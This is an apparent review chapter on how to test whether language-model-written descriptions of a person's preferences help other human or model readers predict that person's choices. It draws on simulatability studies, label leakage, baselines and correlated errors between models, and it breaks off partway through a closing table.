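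People sometimes do as well as GPT-4. Dong and colleagues had crowd workers read the personas for 300 OpinionQA cases and took the majority answer of three workers for each. The majority was right 63.3 per cent of the time, effectively tied with GPT-4 at 62.3 per cent.

Majority voting helped the human readers a little, but it can't explain why the gap with GPT-4 was so much larger in LangPTune. LangPTune's human readers were right 59 per cent of the time with the trained descriptions. If three such readers made independent mistakes, their majority would be right about 63 per cent of the time, still well below GPT-4's 77. A more likely reason is that the personas held little information. Even GPT-4 gained only four or five points from a full persona, so better reading could add little. The films came with long, detailed texts, which left more room for differences in skill or patience.

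Dong and colleagues also asked GPT-4 and the human readers how confident they were. When highly confident, GPT-4 was right in 38 of 48 cases and the human majority in 30 of 42. These samples are too small to show which was more accurate, but they suggest that both have some idea of when a persona contains enough information. A description might help a human predict a few choices very well and not help with the rest, which an average over all cases would not show.

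### Newer work mostly uses people as judges

Since LangPTune, models have done most of the predicting. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (Na, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write profiles of people from their behaviour in economic games and a separate model to simulate what people would do, based on the profiles. Profiles with a single well-chosen feature predicted the distribution of outcomes better than no profile or a general-purpose persona. When the profiles came from a different family of games, the gains were uneven, and some predictions were worse than with no profile. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), GPT-5.4 writes profiles of up to 1,500 words from people's survey answers, with instructions to help "another model" estimate their future answers. Neither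 project tests whether a person could make the same predictions from these profiles.

People in recent studies usually give their own opinions. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), three annotators saw a list of facts about a user and two chatbot replies, one generic and one written using those facts. They said which reply they preferred in light of each fact. On average, they saw only marginal benefits from personalisation, even with recent models, and some open models' replies got worse. This result is a useful check on the large win rates found when models judge each other's replies, but the experiment didn't compare the annotators' preferences with any choice the user had made.

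Ramos and colleagues asked five master's students to rate 50 model-written descriptions from each dataset for fluency, informativeness, conciseness and relevance to the customer's reviews. The students were highly satisfied, apart from complaints about length and repetition. But these ratings didn't measure whether any reader would predict well with the descriptions. In Mamie and van den Bergh's reproduction, the system's own reader could barely pick out the right film.

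### When people judge descriptions of themselves

Other studies ask the people described whether the text sounds like them. People know their own taste best, but this is a different question from whether the text helps someone else predict their choices.

People easily recognise themselves in vague descriptions, such as those in a horoscope, which psychologists call the Barnum effect. "Enjoys a good story with strong characters" would probably please most film-watchers but distinguish very few of them. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (2025) includes a control for this. Staff at the streaming service Deezer rated how well 17 descriptions, shown in random order, matched their taste in music. Twelve described their own listening and five described other users. If people rate the strangers' descriptions nearly as highly as their own, their approval means little.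 Even with this control, a high rating shows only that people recognise themselves in the description.

The most informative experiments measure approval and prediction together. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) ran two such experiments, one on moral dilemmas with 450 people and one on films with 449. They preregistered both, publishing their hypotheses before collecting the data.

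Their method starts with a language model that gives reasons for choosing one option over another and then condenses these reasons into ten dimensions. For films, these include emotional depth, humour, visual spectacle and historical authenticity. A separate step finds a direction for each dimension in the number lists that an embedding model produces. The system then represents a person's taste as ten weights, $\theta_1$ to $\theta_{10}$, and predicts a choice between films $a$ and $a'$ as

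$$P(a \text{ over } a') = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{10} \theta_k u_k\right)$$

where $u_k$ is how much higher $a$ scores than $a'$ on dimension $k$, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a probability. Because each weight has a name, the system can turn it into a sentence such as "You aren't into action intensity".

Everyone made 20 choices. One group only chose. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three sentences about what the choice seemed to reveal. One of these groups could keep or remove each sentence, and the other could change its strength on a five-level scale, which for films ran from "prefer to skip" to "love". The system turned these edits into a second set of weights, $\bar{\theta}$, and fitted the final weights by minimising

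$$-\sum_{t=1}^{20} \log P_\theta(\text{choice}_t) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 + \frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \bar{\theta}\|^2$$

The first term is smaller when the weights explain the person's choices well. The second discourages large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the ones the edits suggest. When $\mu$ is zero, the edits have no effect. This version was the baseline for the two editing groups.

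Wojtowicz and colleagues measured accuracy by predicting each of a person's choices from the others. Participants also compared two summaries of their taste, one from the model with edits and one from the model without. Each summary listed the five dimensions the person supposedly liked most and the five they liked least. Participants then rated one prediction from each model. Positive numbers in the table favour the model with edits.

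| Experiment and type of edit | Change in accuracy | Preference for summary | Difference in prediction rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, keep or remove | +4.5 points | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Dilemmas, five levels | +2.3 points | +0.64 | +0.81 |
| Films, keep or remove | −0.7 points | +1.07 | +0.70 |
| Films, five levels | +2.6 points | +1.37 | +0.52 |

In the film experiment with keep-or-remove edits, the edits had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.84), but people clearly preferred the edited summary and rated its model's prediction higher. Their preference for the summary was more than twice as strong as in the dilemma experiment, where the same kind of edit raised accuracy by 4.5 points. Approval therefore did not show where the edits had improved the model most.

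The two measures don't come from exactly the same model, which complicates the comparison a little. People judged summaries that the system made with fixed settings during the session, while Wojtowicz and colleagues chose the settings for the accuracy figures afterwards, by cross-validation. The prediction ratings also rest on a single pair of options per model, usually one where the models disagreed, so they can differ from average accuracy over 20 choices. Still, choosing the settings afterwards should have favoured accuracy if anything, and even then Wojtowicz and colleagues found no improvement for keep-or-remove edits on films.

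One plausible reason for the mismatch is that people had helped to write the summary they preferred. Someone who removes "You love humour" after choosing a comedy will prefer a summary that leaves humour out. They may be right about their general taste and still choose comedies on most evenings, or they may like to think of themselves as someone who watches historical dramas. In either case, the edit makes the summary fit their view of themselves better without making it more accurate about their choices.

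The edits improved accuracy in the other three comparisons. They helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, and the advantage shrank as it saw more. A person's corrections are therefore useful, particularly for a new customer, but their satisfaction with the corrected description doesn't reliably mean that it predicts better.

Even the accuracy gains are not direct evidence of transfer, because the ten weights made the predictions, not the sentences. No other model or person tried to predict anything from the summaries. The effect was largest in the group that only made choices, where the named dimensions beat ten random directions by 8.1 points on dilemmas and 6.8 on films, but this result also concerns the weights inside one fitted model.

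Film-watchers who see "You like emotional depth" in a summary of their own taste can recall which films moved them and which they found sentimental. A stranger has only the phrase, and has to guess whether it favours *The Color Purple* over a quiet comedy. The same problem applies to CLIPR's household rules, which 96.7 per cent of its participants accepted as accurate. To test whether someone's approval or edits make a description more useful to others, researchers would have to give a second reader the versions from before and after the edits and compare the reader's predictions on the same held-out choices.

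## What simulatability tests in explainable AI teach about readers

Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make models' decisions understandable, have long run a similar test using explanations of models instead of people. They give a reader an explanation of a model and check whether the reader can predict the model's outputs on new inputs. The explanation's simulatability is how well the reader predicts those outputs. These tests have exposed ways for a reader to score well without learning anything from the text, most of which also apply to preference descriptions.

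### How a simulatability test works

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) divides the test into three phases. In one of its tasks, a classifier assigns an occupation to each short biography. In the initial phase, the reader learns what the task is and may get a general explanation of the classifier, such as the words that count towards "surgeon". In the learning phase, the reader sees some biographies with the occupations the classifier chose, possibly with an explanation of each decision. In the evaluation phase, the reader sees new biographies and predicts what the classifier chose. The reader gets no explanations in this phase because they could give away the answers.

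The score is the share of correct predictions:

$$S(e) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\left[\Psi(x_i, e) = f(x_i)\right]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\Psi$ is the reader, $e$ stands for the explanations and $x_i$ is a new biography. The bracket is one if the reader and the classifier agree and zero otherwise. Researchers compare $S(e)$ with $S(\varnothing)$, the same reader's score without explanations.

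A reader's prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's choice, even when that choice is wrong. If the classifier mistook a surgeon for a dentist, the reader should predict "dentist". An accurate classifier rarely makes such mistakes, so a reader could match it almost every time by working out the true occupation. Poché and colleagues therefore select the biographies so that the classifier gets half of them wrong.

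In a variant called counterfactual simulatability, the reader sees one question, the model's answer and an explanation, then predicts the model's answer to an altered question. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which a model said that Dustin Hoffman's Oscars can't replace the pins in a bowling alley. The reader has to predict the model's answer if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of standard pins.

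Most parts of a simulatability test have an equivalent in a test of preference descriptions:

| Simulatability test | Test of a preference description |
|---|---|
| The model | The person |
| Explanation of the model | Preference description |
| Examples of the model's decisions | The person's past choices |
| The model's output on a new input | Held-out choice |
| Score without the explanation | No-description baseline |

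A preference description differs from a model's explanation of its own answer mainly in that it describes a person and is written by a third party. A model might have some access to how it reached its answer, although researchers doubt that such explanations are reliable. The writer of a preference description has only the person's choices to work from. Testing the description is also harder, because researchers can run a classifier on thousands of altered biographies but can't ask a film-watcher to make thousands of extra choices.

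Another difference is that a biography has a correct occupation regardless of what the classifier chose, while a choice between two films has no correct answer apart from the person's own. The closest equivalent to a correct occupation is the film most people would choose, which a well-informed reader may know without a description.

### Models in place of human readers

Tests with people are expensive, so researchers began to use language models as readers. Mills and colleagues did this in 2023. For ConSim, Poché and colleagues later ran GPT-4o-mini through 24,560 combinations of datasets, classifiers, explanation methods and other settings for about seven dollars.

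Poché and colleagues also had Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro read a subset of the explanations. All three models ranked the explanation methods in nearly the same order. This agreement makes the ranking look reliable for models, but they acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods similarly.

When GPT-4o-mini could see the real names of the occupations, explanations made no clear difference to its score. Poché and colleagues suspected that it was classifying the biographies itself without using the explanations. When they replaced names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

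### When the reader already knows the answer

A follow-up study, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), examined both results using four model readers: Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B, Phi-4 and the older Llama-3.1-8B. The readers had to predict the outputs of classifiers on six datasets, which covered occupations, film reviews, news topics and emotions. The explanations they received were lists of concepts the classifier responds to, scores for individual words, or written reasons for its decisions.

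In one condition, the readers got only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples of the classifier's decisions and no explanations. They still scored above 0.7 on several datasets. The classifier was right on half of the test cases, so a reader that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Even if the reader matched all of the classifier's correct decisions, it could only reach 0.7 by also matching 40 per cent of its errors:

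$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$$

Some texts probably mislead both models in the same way, so one model could match some of the classifier's errors without any information about it. For example, a surgeon's biography that is mostly about teeth could make both choose "dentist".

Explanations added little to this. For Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4, average scores were around 0.64 to 0.68 in every condition. Lists of concepts generally raised these scores by one to three points over the matching condition without explanations. Written reasons didn't reliably help any of the three models.

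Explanation quality also seemed to matter surprisingly little. In a test with dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method explained "dentist" with words like "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against "dentist". Qwen's average score was 0.712 with both.

Readers most clearly did the task themselves, instead of predicting the classifier's answers, on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the classifier had to label as positive or negative. All four readers mostly gave the correct label, and because the classifier was wrong on half the reviews, they agreed with it only about half the time. Poché and colleagues also told Qwen explicitly to reproduce another classifier's output, even when Qwen disagreed, which generally lowered its scores.

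Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85 per cent of the time. Much of this agreement probably comes from the models' prior knowledge rather than from understanding the explanations, because each model's predictions stayed mostly the same whether or not it had explanations. Two readers of a preference description could likewise agree because both know which film is more popular.

Llama-3.1-8B had the reverse pattern. Its average score fell with every type of explanation, significantly in four of the five comparisons. It also matched the classifiers less often than the other readers did, and Poché and colleagues suggest that it may be less capable. Researchers who tested only this reader would have concluded that the explanations were harmful.

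Explanations helped most in the tests with closely related emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where the readers did worse without them. This fits the theory that readers rely on prior knowledge when a task is easy. It doesn't prove that readers ignored the explanations elsewhere, and Poché and colleagues don't claim it does. All four models were small and answered without reasoning first. A stronger model might make better use of an explanation, but it would also have more prior knowledge.

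For preference descriptions, the equivalent shortcut is to predict what most people choose. The no-description baseline keeps the description from getting credit for this, but a good description can still get too little credit. A reader that relies on popularity may ignore an excellent description, so its gain over the baseline would be close to zero and the researchers might conclude that the description contained nothing useful. This could partly explain GPT-4.1's small gains on PRISM.

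### When the text gives away the answer

Replacing the class names with labels like "Class_0" is supposed to block the first shortcut. The reader may recognise a surgeon's biography, but it has to use the classifier's decisions and the explanations to work out which label stands for surgeons. With neither, it should do no better than chance.

To test this safeguard, Poché and colleagues invented a deliberately useless explanation method. For each class, it lists only the name of the class as a concept. When the reader can see the real names, this amounts to saying that the classifier chooses "surgeon" because of "surgeon". Qwen's average score with this method was within 0.002 of its score without explanations.

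With anonymous labels, the same method beat all the others, outscoring the best genuine method by 0.022 on average and no explanation by 0.138. The explanation now linked "Class_0" to "surgeon", so the reader knew what the label meant and could go back to classifying the biographies itself, without having learned anything about how the classifier makes decisions or where it goes wrong.

This is a form of label leakage, in which an explanation raises the score by revealing the answer or the key to it. Hase and colleagues proposed a version of simulatability that adjusts for leakage in 2020, before ConSim. Poché and colleagues point out that removing class names from the explanations wouldn't fully solve the problem, because other words can reveal the same information. For example, "scalpel" and "operating theatre" would identify the surgeons just as well.

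A preference description can similarly leak the answer by naming the items the person chose. If the writer has seen that someone preferred *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade* to *In the Line of Fire*, it can write "loves *Indiana Jones and the Last Crusade*". Any reader, human or model, would predict this choice correctly. The gain would transfer perfectly between readers, but it wouldn't show that the description had captured the person's taste.

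Keeping the held-out choices from the writer prevents the simplest version of this, but it may not be enough if the dataset contains near-duplicates, such as a DVD and a Blu-ray of the same film, or several episodes of one series. Banning titles isn't enough either, because "enjoys adventures about a whip-carrying archaeologist" identifies the film almost as clearly as its title would.

Naming an item isn't always leakage, though. When Llama 2 listed *The Matrix* among a person's favourites, it was reporting a past rating, which a reader could use to predict the person's opinion of other science fiction. That is legitimate evidence of taste if the held-out choice is between two other films, but it gives away the answer if *The Matrix* is one of the options.

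### People and models on the same questions

If a model reader predicted much as people do, researchers could use it to find out whether a description would work for a human. The January 2026 study by Hong and Roth tested both model and human readers on explanations that models gave of their own answers. The questions came from StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require some general knowledge and a step or two of reasoning.

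Hong and Roth altered each question in seven ways. For three of these, a different language model wrote follow-up questions. The other four made more controlled changes: replacing a key term, adjusting a quantity (from "all" to "some", for instance), adding relevant facts, or reversing an assumption, as in the question about the modified Oscars.

The human readers were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. For 50 starting questions, they saw GPT-4's answer and predicted its answers to the follow-up questions. They predicted first without an explanation and then with one, either GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning or a justification it had written after answering. They also rated their confidence from one to five.

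Their accuracy rose from 61.4 to 63.4 per cent, or by about 15 correct answers out of 700. That difference is too small to show that the explanations helped. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, far out of proportion to the change in accuracy, though some of that increase could come from practice because the condition with explanations came second.

Participants' comments suggest why. People did well when the explanation stated a rule that also applied to the follow-up question. In other cases, a persuasive detail misled them. One person saw that an explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. A vivid sentence in a preference description could similarly make a reader surer of a prediction without making the prediction more accurate.

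GPT-3.5-turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1 did the same task on the full set of questions. Across all the explanations, GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy rose by about 31 points and GPT-4.1's by about 15. These gains aren't comparable with the smaller human gain, because the models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, while people always had to choose yes or no.

The results for one combination, GPT-4's follow-up questions with its step-by-step reasoning, show how much this matters:

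| GPT-4.1 as the reader | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions it attempted | 76.8% | 91.9% | +15.1 points |
| Correct, out of all questions | 66.0% | 80.9% | +14.9 points |
| Correct, out of those it attempted | 86.0% | 88.1% | +2.1 points |

Most of the gain came from GPT-4.1 attempting more questions. If it had flipped a coin instead of declining to answer, its score would have risen from about 78 to 85 per cent, half the reported gain. The explanation may still have given it good reason to attempt more, but the human readers could not raise their scores this way.

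Hong and Roth report that, on the questions people also answered, the model's prediction matched the human one 60.1 per cent of the time without explanations and 59.1 per cent with them. These figures match the results for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4.1 agreed with people less often, averaging about 57 per cent across the seven types of follow-up, with or without explanations. Two readers guessing at random would agree half the time.

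Even the agreement above 50 per cent doesn't mean that people and models interpret explanations in the same way. Suppose people are right 63 per cent of the time and a model is right 80 per cent of the time. They would agree on 58 per cent of yes/no questions even if their mistakes were completely unrelated:

$$0.63 \times 0.80 + 0.37 \times 0.20 \approx 0.58$$

Explanations also lowered GPT-4.1's agreement with people on some follow-up questions and raised it on others. Agreement fell from 72 to 52 per cent on questions that adjusted a quantity, and rose from 34 to 60 per cent on questions that reversed an assumption. These figures seem to come from only about 50 questions each, so some of the change is probably noise.

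So neither model is a good substitute for a human reader on individual questions. A model could still be useful for comparing texts if the explanations that help it most also help people most. Poché and colleagues cite earlier work in which results from model readers correlated strongly with results from people, but Hong and Roth's data offer little evidence of such a link. People improved most, by six points, on the follow-ups with added facts, where GPT-4.1 improved least with GPT-4's explanations. GPT-4.1 was already attempting nearly all of those questions, so its smaller improvement may again reflect the scoring rule.

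In LangPTune, GPT-4 did about 18 points better than people with the same preference descriptions. A good result with GPT-4.1 or a newer model would therefore be weak evidence that a person could use a description, and a bad result wouldn't rule that out.

### Fluent wording

A well-written description does not necessarily work for more readers, because it can be plausible without being useful. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, which is how coherent and understandable it seems to people, from its utility, which is whether it helps them achieve a goal.

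*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, June 2026) tested the effect of fluent wording, using only models as readers. Three small models answered 1,204 questions about Wikipedia passages, and a separate method found the sentence in the passage that most influenced each answer. One version of the explanation quoted this sentence after a stock opening ("The model mainly relies on..."). In another version, GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into one fluent sentence, with instructions not to add facts.

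GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The share of predictions that exactly matched the model's answer rose by 9.9 to 16.9 points with the quoted sentence, depending on the model, but by only 1.7 to 2.4 points with the fluent version.

One pair of explanations suggests what the rewriting lost. According to the original sentence, Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in steam engines in 1804 and patented his engine in 1805. GPT-4o-mini's version mentions the patent but leaves out the invention. It is easier to read, but it wouldn't help a reader answer a question about what happened in 1804.

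The quoted sentence may therefore have helped by supplying facts from the passage rather than by revealing how the model works. The prompts that Hong and Roth print don't include the passage, and even a randomly chosen sentence raised GPT-5-mini's score for Llama by 4.5 points. The models' own step-by-step reasoning helped most, but much of the benefit wasn't specific to one model either. Llama's reasoning raised GPT-5-mini's score by 24.0 points for predicting Llama's answers and by an average of 18.2 points for predicting the other two models' answers.

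The rewriting result comes from factual questions, so it may not apply fully to descriptions of taste, but rewriting could easily cause the same loss there. If an editor changes "dislikes most war films but gave *Dunkirk* five stars" to "has a nuanced appreciation of war films", the sentence reads more smoothly, but the reader can no longer predict which war films the person would like.

Hong and Roth gave the explanations of Llama's answers to a second reader, DeepSeek-R1. The table shows each reader's percentage-point gain in exact matches.

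| Explanation of Llama's answer | GPT-5-mini reads | DeepSeek-R1 reads |
|---|---|---|
| Most important word | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Quoted sentence | 16.9 | 3.9 |
| Fluent version | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Justification after answering | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 24.0 | 17.9 |

GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two readers, both gained most from the step-by-step reasoning and very little from the fluent version. But the quoted sentence helped GPT-5-mini four times as much as DeepSeek-R1, even though it came from Wikipedia and neither model had written it. With the fluent version, the two readers made the same prediction only 14 per cent of the time, largely because DeepSeek-R1 was much more likely to predict that Llama would call the question unanswerable. A difference like this could be mistaken for a failure of cross-reader transfer when the readers only differ in how readily they commit to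 an answer.

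## What successful or failed transfer shows

If a description helps a second reader to predict a person's choices, it is tempting to conclude that the information is in the text, and not in some private understanding between the writer and the original reader. That conclusion needs three premises:

1. The new reader could not have predicted the choices as well without the description.
2. The description does not name the answers.
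3. The two readers share no private convention, whether learned together or inherited.

If all three hold, the ordinary meaning of the text must be helping. Testing whether the text captures this particular person or people in general also requires descriptions of other people.

### No description, or someone else's

The no-description baseline tests the first premise, but the result depends on how researchers remove the text. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) trained a small module that lets a frozen Qwen model use a person's history of six news articles when it sorts a new article into one of 15 categories. The study used raw histories, but the same controls would work for written descriptions. Accuracy was 79.4 per cent with the person's own history. Hiding the history from the same model lowered accuracy to 74.5 per cent, which suggests that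 the history adds nearly five points. But a version trained without histories from the start reached 77.1 per cent, so the fairer estimate is 2.3 points. A fitted reader may perform poorly without text if its training always included text. Its baseline should therefore be a copy trained separately without the text, as in Sorensen and colleagues' study.

Romanova and colleagues also gave the model other people's histories:

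| History | Accuracy | Loss compared with own history |
|---|---|---|
| The person's own | 79.4% | – |
| Other people's articles, matched by category and content | 78.4% | 0.9 points |
| A similar person's | 75.8% | 3.6 points |
| A random person's | 69.2% | 10.1 points |

Most of the ten-point drop with a random person's history comes from the harm done by the wrong history, because the resulting 69.2 per cent is 7.9 points below what the model trained without histories achieved. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of personalisation than it looks. In the music study *Textual User Taste*, harm from the wrong description likewise accounted for about 60 per cent of the difference between the right and wrong descriptions.

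A random person usually differs from the target in broad subject matter as well as individual detail. If a horror fan's description beats a description of someone who likes musicals, it may convey only that the person likes horror, which could be equally true of thousands of others. A fairer test of individual detail would use another horror fan's description. For people who weren't in the training data, Romanova and colleagues found that a person's own history beat a similar person's by only 0.65 points, which was within the margin of error. When they pasted the histories into the prompt as text, with no training, the advantage was 2.3 points.

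A model trained as a reader should be given this test only with people who were not in its training data. Romanova and colleagues trained some models with each person's history replaced throughout by that of the same similar stranger, and accuracy was still 78.9 per cent. The models may have learned what the stranger's articles were about, or they may have used the stranger's history to identify the person.

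Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, apply the idea to single records in a person's history. They score how personal a record $d$ is by

$$\left[\ell(S) - \ell(S_{-d})\right]_+ - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[\ell(S_{-d} \oplus d'_k) - \ell(S_{-d})\right]_+$$

where $\ell$ is the average log probability that the reader gives to the words of the correct answer, $S$ is the set of records and $S_{-d}$ is the same set without $d$. Each $d'_k$ is another person's record, inserted in place of $d$, and the plus sign turns negative values into zero. They match the replacements on subject and length without looking at what the other person did. A record can help just by showing the reader what a typical answer looks like, and the second term subtracts that benefit. They give no credit if the whole set does worse than an empty one, since a harmful history could otherwise look good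 next to even more harmful replacements. Researchers could score the sentences of a preference description in the same way.

Extra text can also change a reader's judgments, whether or not it describes the person accurately. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), an evaluator who knew nothing about the user preferred a reply written without the user's profile in 62.5 per cent of comparisons. That fell to 54.8 per cent when the evaluator saw the profile. Scrambling the profile removed 57 per cent of this shift, so 43 per cent of it remained even when the profile was wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) also controls for the amount of text, using a long technical conversation that contains no profile of the user.

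Readers may also rely on popularity to make their predictions. Poché and colleagues recommend using extra test cases that the classifier got wrong. For film-watchers, the equivalent is extra choices in which the person picked the less popular film. A reader that always predicts the popular film would get all of these wrong, so the description would have more room to improve its predictions.

### Removing the names of items

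The second premise requires that the description doesn't name the answers. Removing only the titles in the held-out choice, along with their near-duplicates, tests for leaked answers. Removing every title also tests whether the reader depends on knowledge of films, but accuracy could also drop because the reader has lost legitimate evidence of taste.

In *TEARS*, Penaloza, Wu and Gouvert (2024) instructed their writer to leave out titles and ratings, partly to make the descriptions more expressive. But Llama 2 named six films after being told not to quote any, so researchers also need to search the finished text and the underlying data. Romanova and colleagues found that only one of 1,605 test articles also appeared in the person's own history. Removing the 10% of test articles that most resembled the person's history barely changed the advantage over a similar person's history, so near-duplicates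 didn't explain that advantage.

For survey answers, the leak may come from a nearly identical question. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and had a model predict their answers to a long-running social survey. The researchers removed test questions that overlapped substantially with the interview or with other survey questions.

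### Conventions that models share

The third premise is the hardest to defend when both readers are models. Developers train different models on much of the same internet text, and often on text that other models wrote. AlignXplore+, for example, learned from Qwen3-32B's descriptions. If two models have picked up the same odd association, their agreement isn't independent evidence that a description makes ordinary sense.

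Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes. Among 71 models that answered the same multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Twenty models also rated how well CVs fitted job descriptions, which is closer to predicting preferences because there is no fixed right answer. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, errors relative to human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65.

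With errors that correlated this strongly, adding more models would do little to make the evidence independent. The average of five models' ratings would be about as reliable as the average of 1.4 independent ones:

$$\frac{5}{1 + 4 \times 0.65} \approx 1.4$$

The true problem is probably smaller, because some of the correlation comes from the human ratings. If a human rated one CV unusually harshly, every model would seem too generous about it.

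Using readers from unrelated model families helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. On those multiple-choice questions, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was more than 13 points higher. On a larger leaderboard, agreement was about 7 points higher for models from the same company and about 8 points higher for models with the same architecture. Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both were wrong. They knew of no public connection between the two, so researchers can't always tell from the names which models are unrelated.

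Researchers can also measure directly how much two readers' errors overlap. The measure that Kim and colleagues used is uninformative when there are only two films to choose from, because two wrong readers always give the same answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) counts shared wrong answers as a proportion of the cases in which at least one model is wrong. Two independent readers that are each right 70 per cent of the time would both be wrong in 9 per cent of cases, and at least one would be wrong in 51 per cent, so their overlap would be about 18 per cent. A much higher figure would suggest that the readers share something, though the cause might only be that some people's choices are unpredictable. A rise in overlap when the readers get the description would be a stronger sign that they share something.

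The strength of this objection depends on how the models acquired the convention. If a writer and a recommender invented a code during joint training, as LangPTune's could have done, an outside model could not have learned it. Successful transfer to that outside model is therefore good evidence against an invented code, even if all three models learned from the same websites. It is weak evidence against an association that the models learned from those websites or from one another's outputs.

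Tests with human readers better address the worry about inherited associations, because people and language models have little in common beyond ordinary language. People did better than chance with LangPTune's trained descriptions, although GPT-4 consistently outperformed them regardless of the text. But that experiment had no condition without text, so it doesn't fully satisfy the first premise.

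### Changing the words or the meaning

Researchers can also look for a private convention by changing the wording of each description while keeping its meaning. They could have another model paraphrase the descriptions, then give both versions to the original reader and the new one. The paraphrasing model should come from a different family from the writer and both readers, since Gisler and colleagues found that faithful paraphrases can carry traces of the model that wrote them.

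Paraphrasing a description can reduce a reader's gain from it either by removing a code in the wording or by losing facts. Comparing the drops for different readers helps distinguish the two. Suppose the original reader's gain falls from 12 points to 5, while an unrelated model's falls only from 8 to 7. Lost facts should reduce both gains, so the larger drop suggests that the original reader had relied on the wording. If both gains fall by half, lost facts are the more likely explanation.

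Translating the description into another language and back would disturb word choice and word order more thoroughly. It would probably preserve sentence order, so a code based on that order could survive unless the researchers also shuffled the sentences. Translation can also introduce mistakes, for example by garbling a term like "screwball comedy". Park and colleagues used a related control on interviews, turning them into bullet points to separate what people said from how they said it.

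Reversal instead changes the meaning while keeping most of the wording. If "loves horror" becomes "hates horror", predictions about horror films should change direction, and predictions about unrelated choices should stay the same. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) explains why both checks are necessary. In its example, a persona's attitude to risk changes, and the model answers questions about both risk and favourite colours. If the colour choices stay the same, the model may have applied the change selectively or ignored the persona altogether, and only its answers about risk can show which.

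Penaloza and colleagues had GPT-4 swap people's favourite and least favourite genres, and they report that their recommender responded to such edits. Mamie and van den Bergh got almost no response from a different recommender, so the result seems to depend heavily on the system. Hyk and Saisubramanian negated all of CLIPR's household rules, but mainly to see whether later feedback could repair the damage. Reversing a description shows whether the reader responds to what it says, but not whether it was true of the person in the first place.

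### Why a new reader may fail

When a description doesn't help a new reader, it may be empty or full of private cues, or the reader may lack the skill to use it. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences* (2025), models chose between options such as flights, with or without a statement of what the user wanted. The statement helped a Llama model on all four datasets with one of the two selection methods. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, most of the differences were within the margin of error. The statements must have contained something useful, since they helped Llama. The suggested explanation is that the small Gemini model used them less reliably.

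*ProcessPrefBench* (2026) also found large differences between models. Written preferences raised the score for how well an answer suited the user by 0.427 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.192 for GPT-4o and 0.114 for Qwen-Max. A researcher who tested only Qwen-Max would think the text was much less useful. The benchmark covers only two users, so these figures may not be typical.

A reader may understand a description and still not think to apply it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) found that models followed stated preferences less well in new situations than in the original ones. With a reminder, their answers improved, and several models did better in the new situations than they had in the original ones without it. Since the reminder shouldn't give a model any new information about the user, some of the failures were probably lapses of attention rather than a lack of knowledge, which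 would require an explanation.

Giving the same reader the raw history helps distinguish a poor description from a poor reader. If the history helps and the description doesn't, the writer probably left out something important. If neither helps, the reader may not be able to use either, or the history may not predict the choices. In the revised version of the interview study by Park and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 predicted 59.7 per cent of people's survey answers from short paragraphs they had written about themselves. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 59.3 per cent. With each person's interview and other survey answers, the same model scored 72.8 per cent, so the short paragraphs caused the low score.

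People gave the same survey answers two weeks later only 79.5 per cent of the time, so a reader with 73 per cent accuracy was closer to the realistic limit than it appears. On economic games, the richer material didn't improve predictions. This could mean that interviews and surveys contain little information about how people behave in such games, or that the model couldn't infer it from them.

### The possible outcomes

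If a description helps the reader it was written for, researchers can test it on other models and on people. The table shows which questions each result would leave unanswered.

| Who else gains | Most likely reading | Other explanations | Useful next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and people | The ordinary meaning helps | The text describes most people, or it gives away answers | A similar person's description; no titles from the held-out choices |
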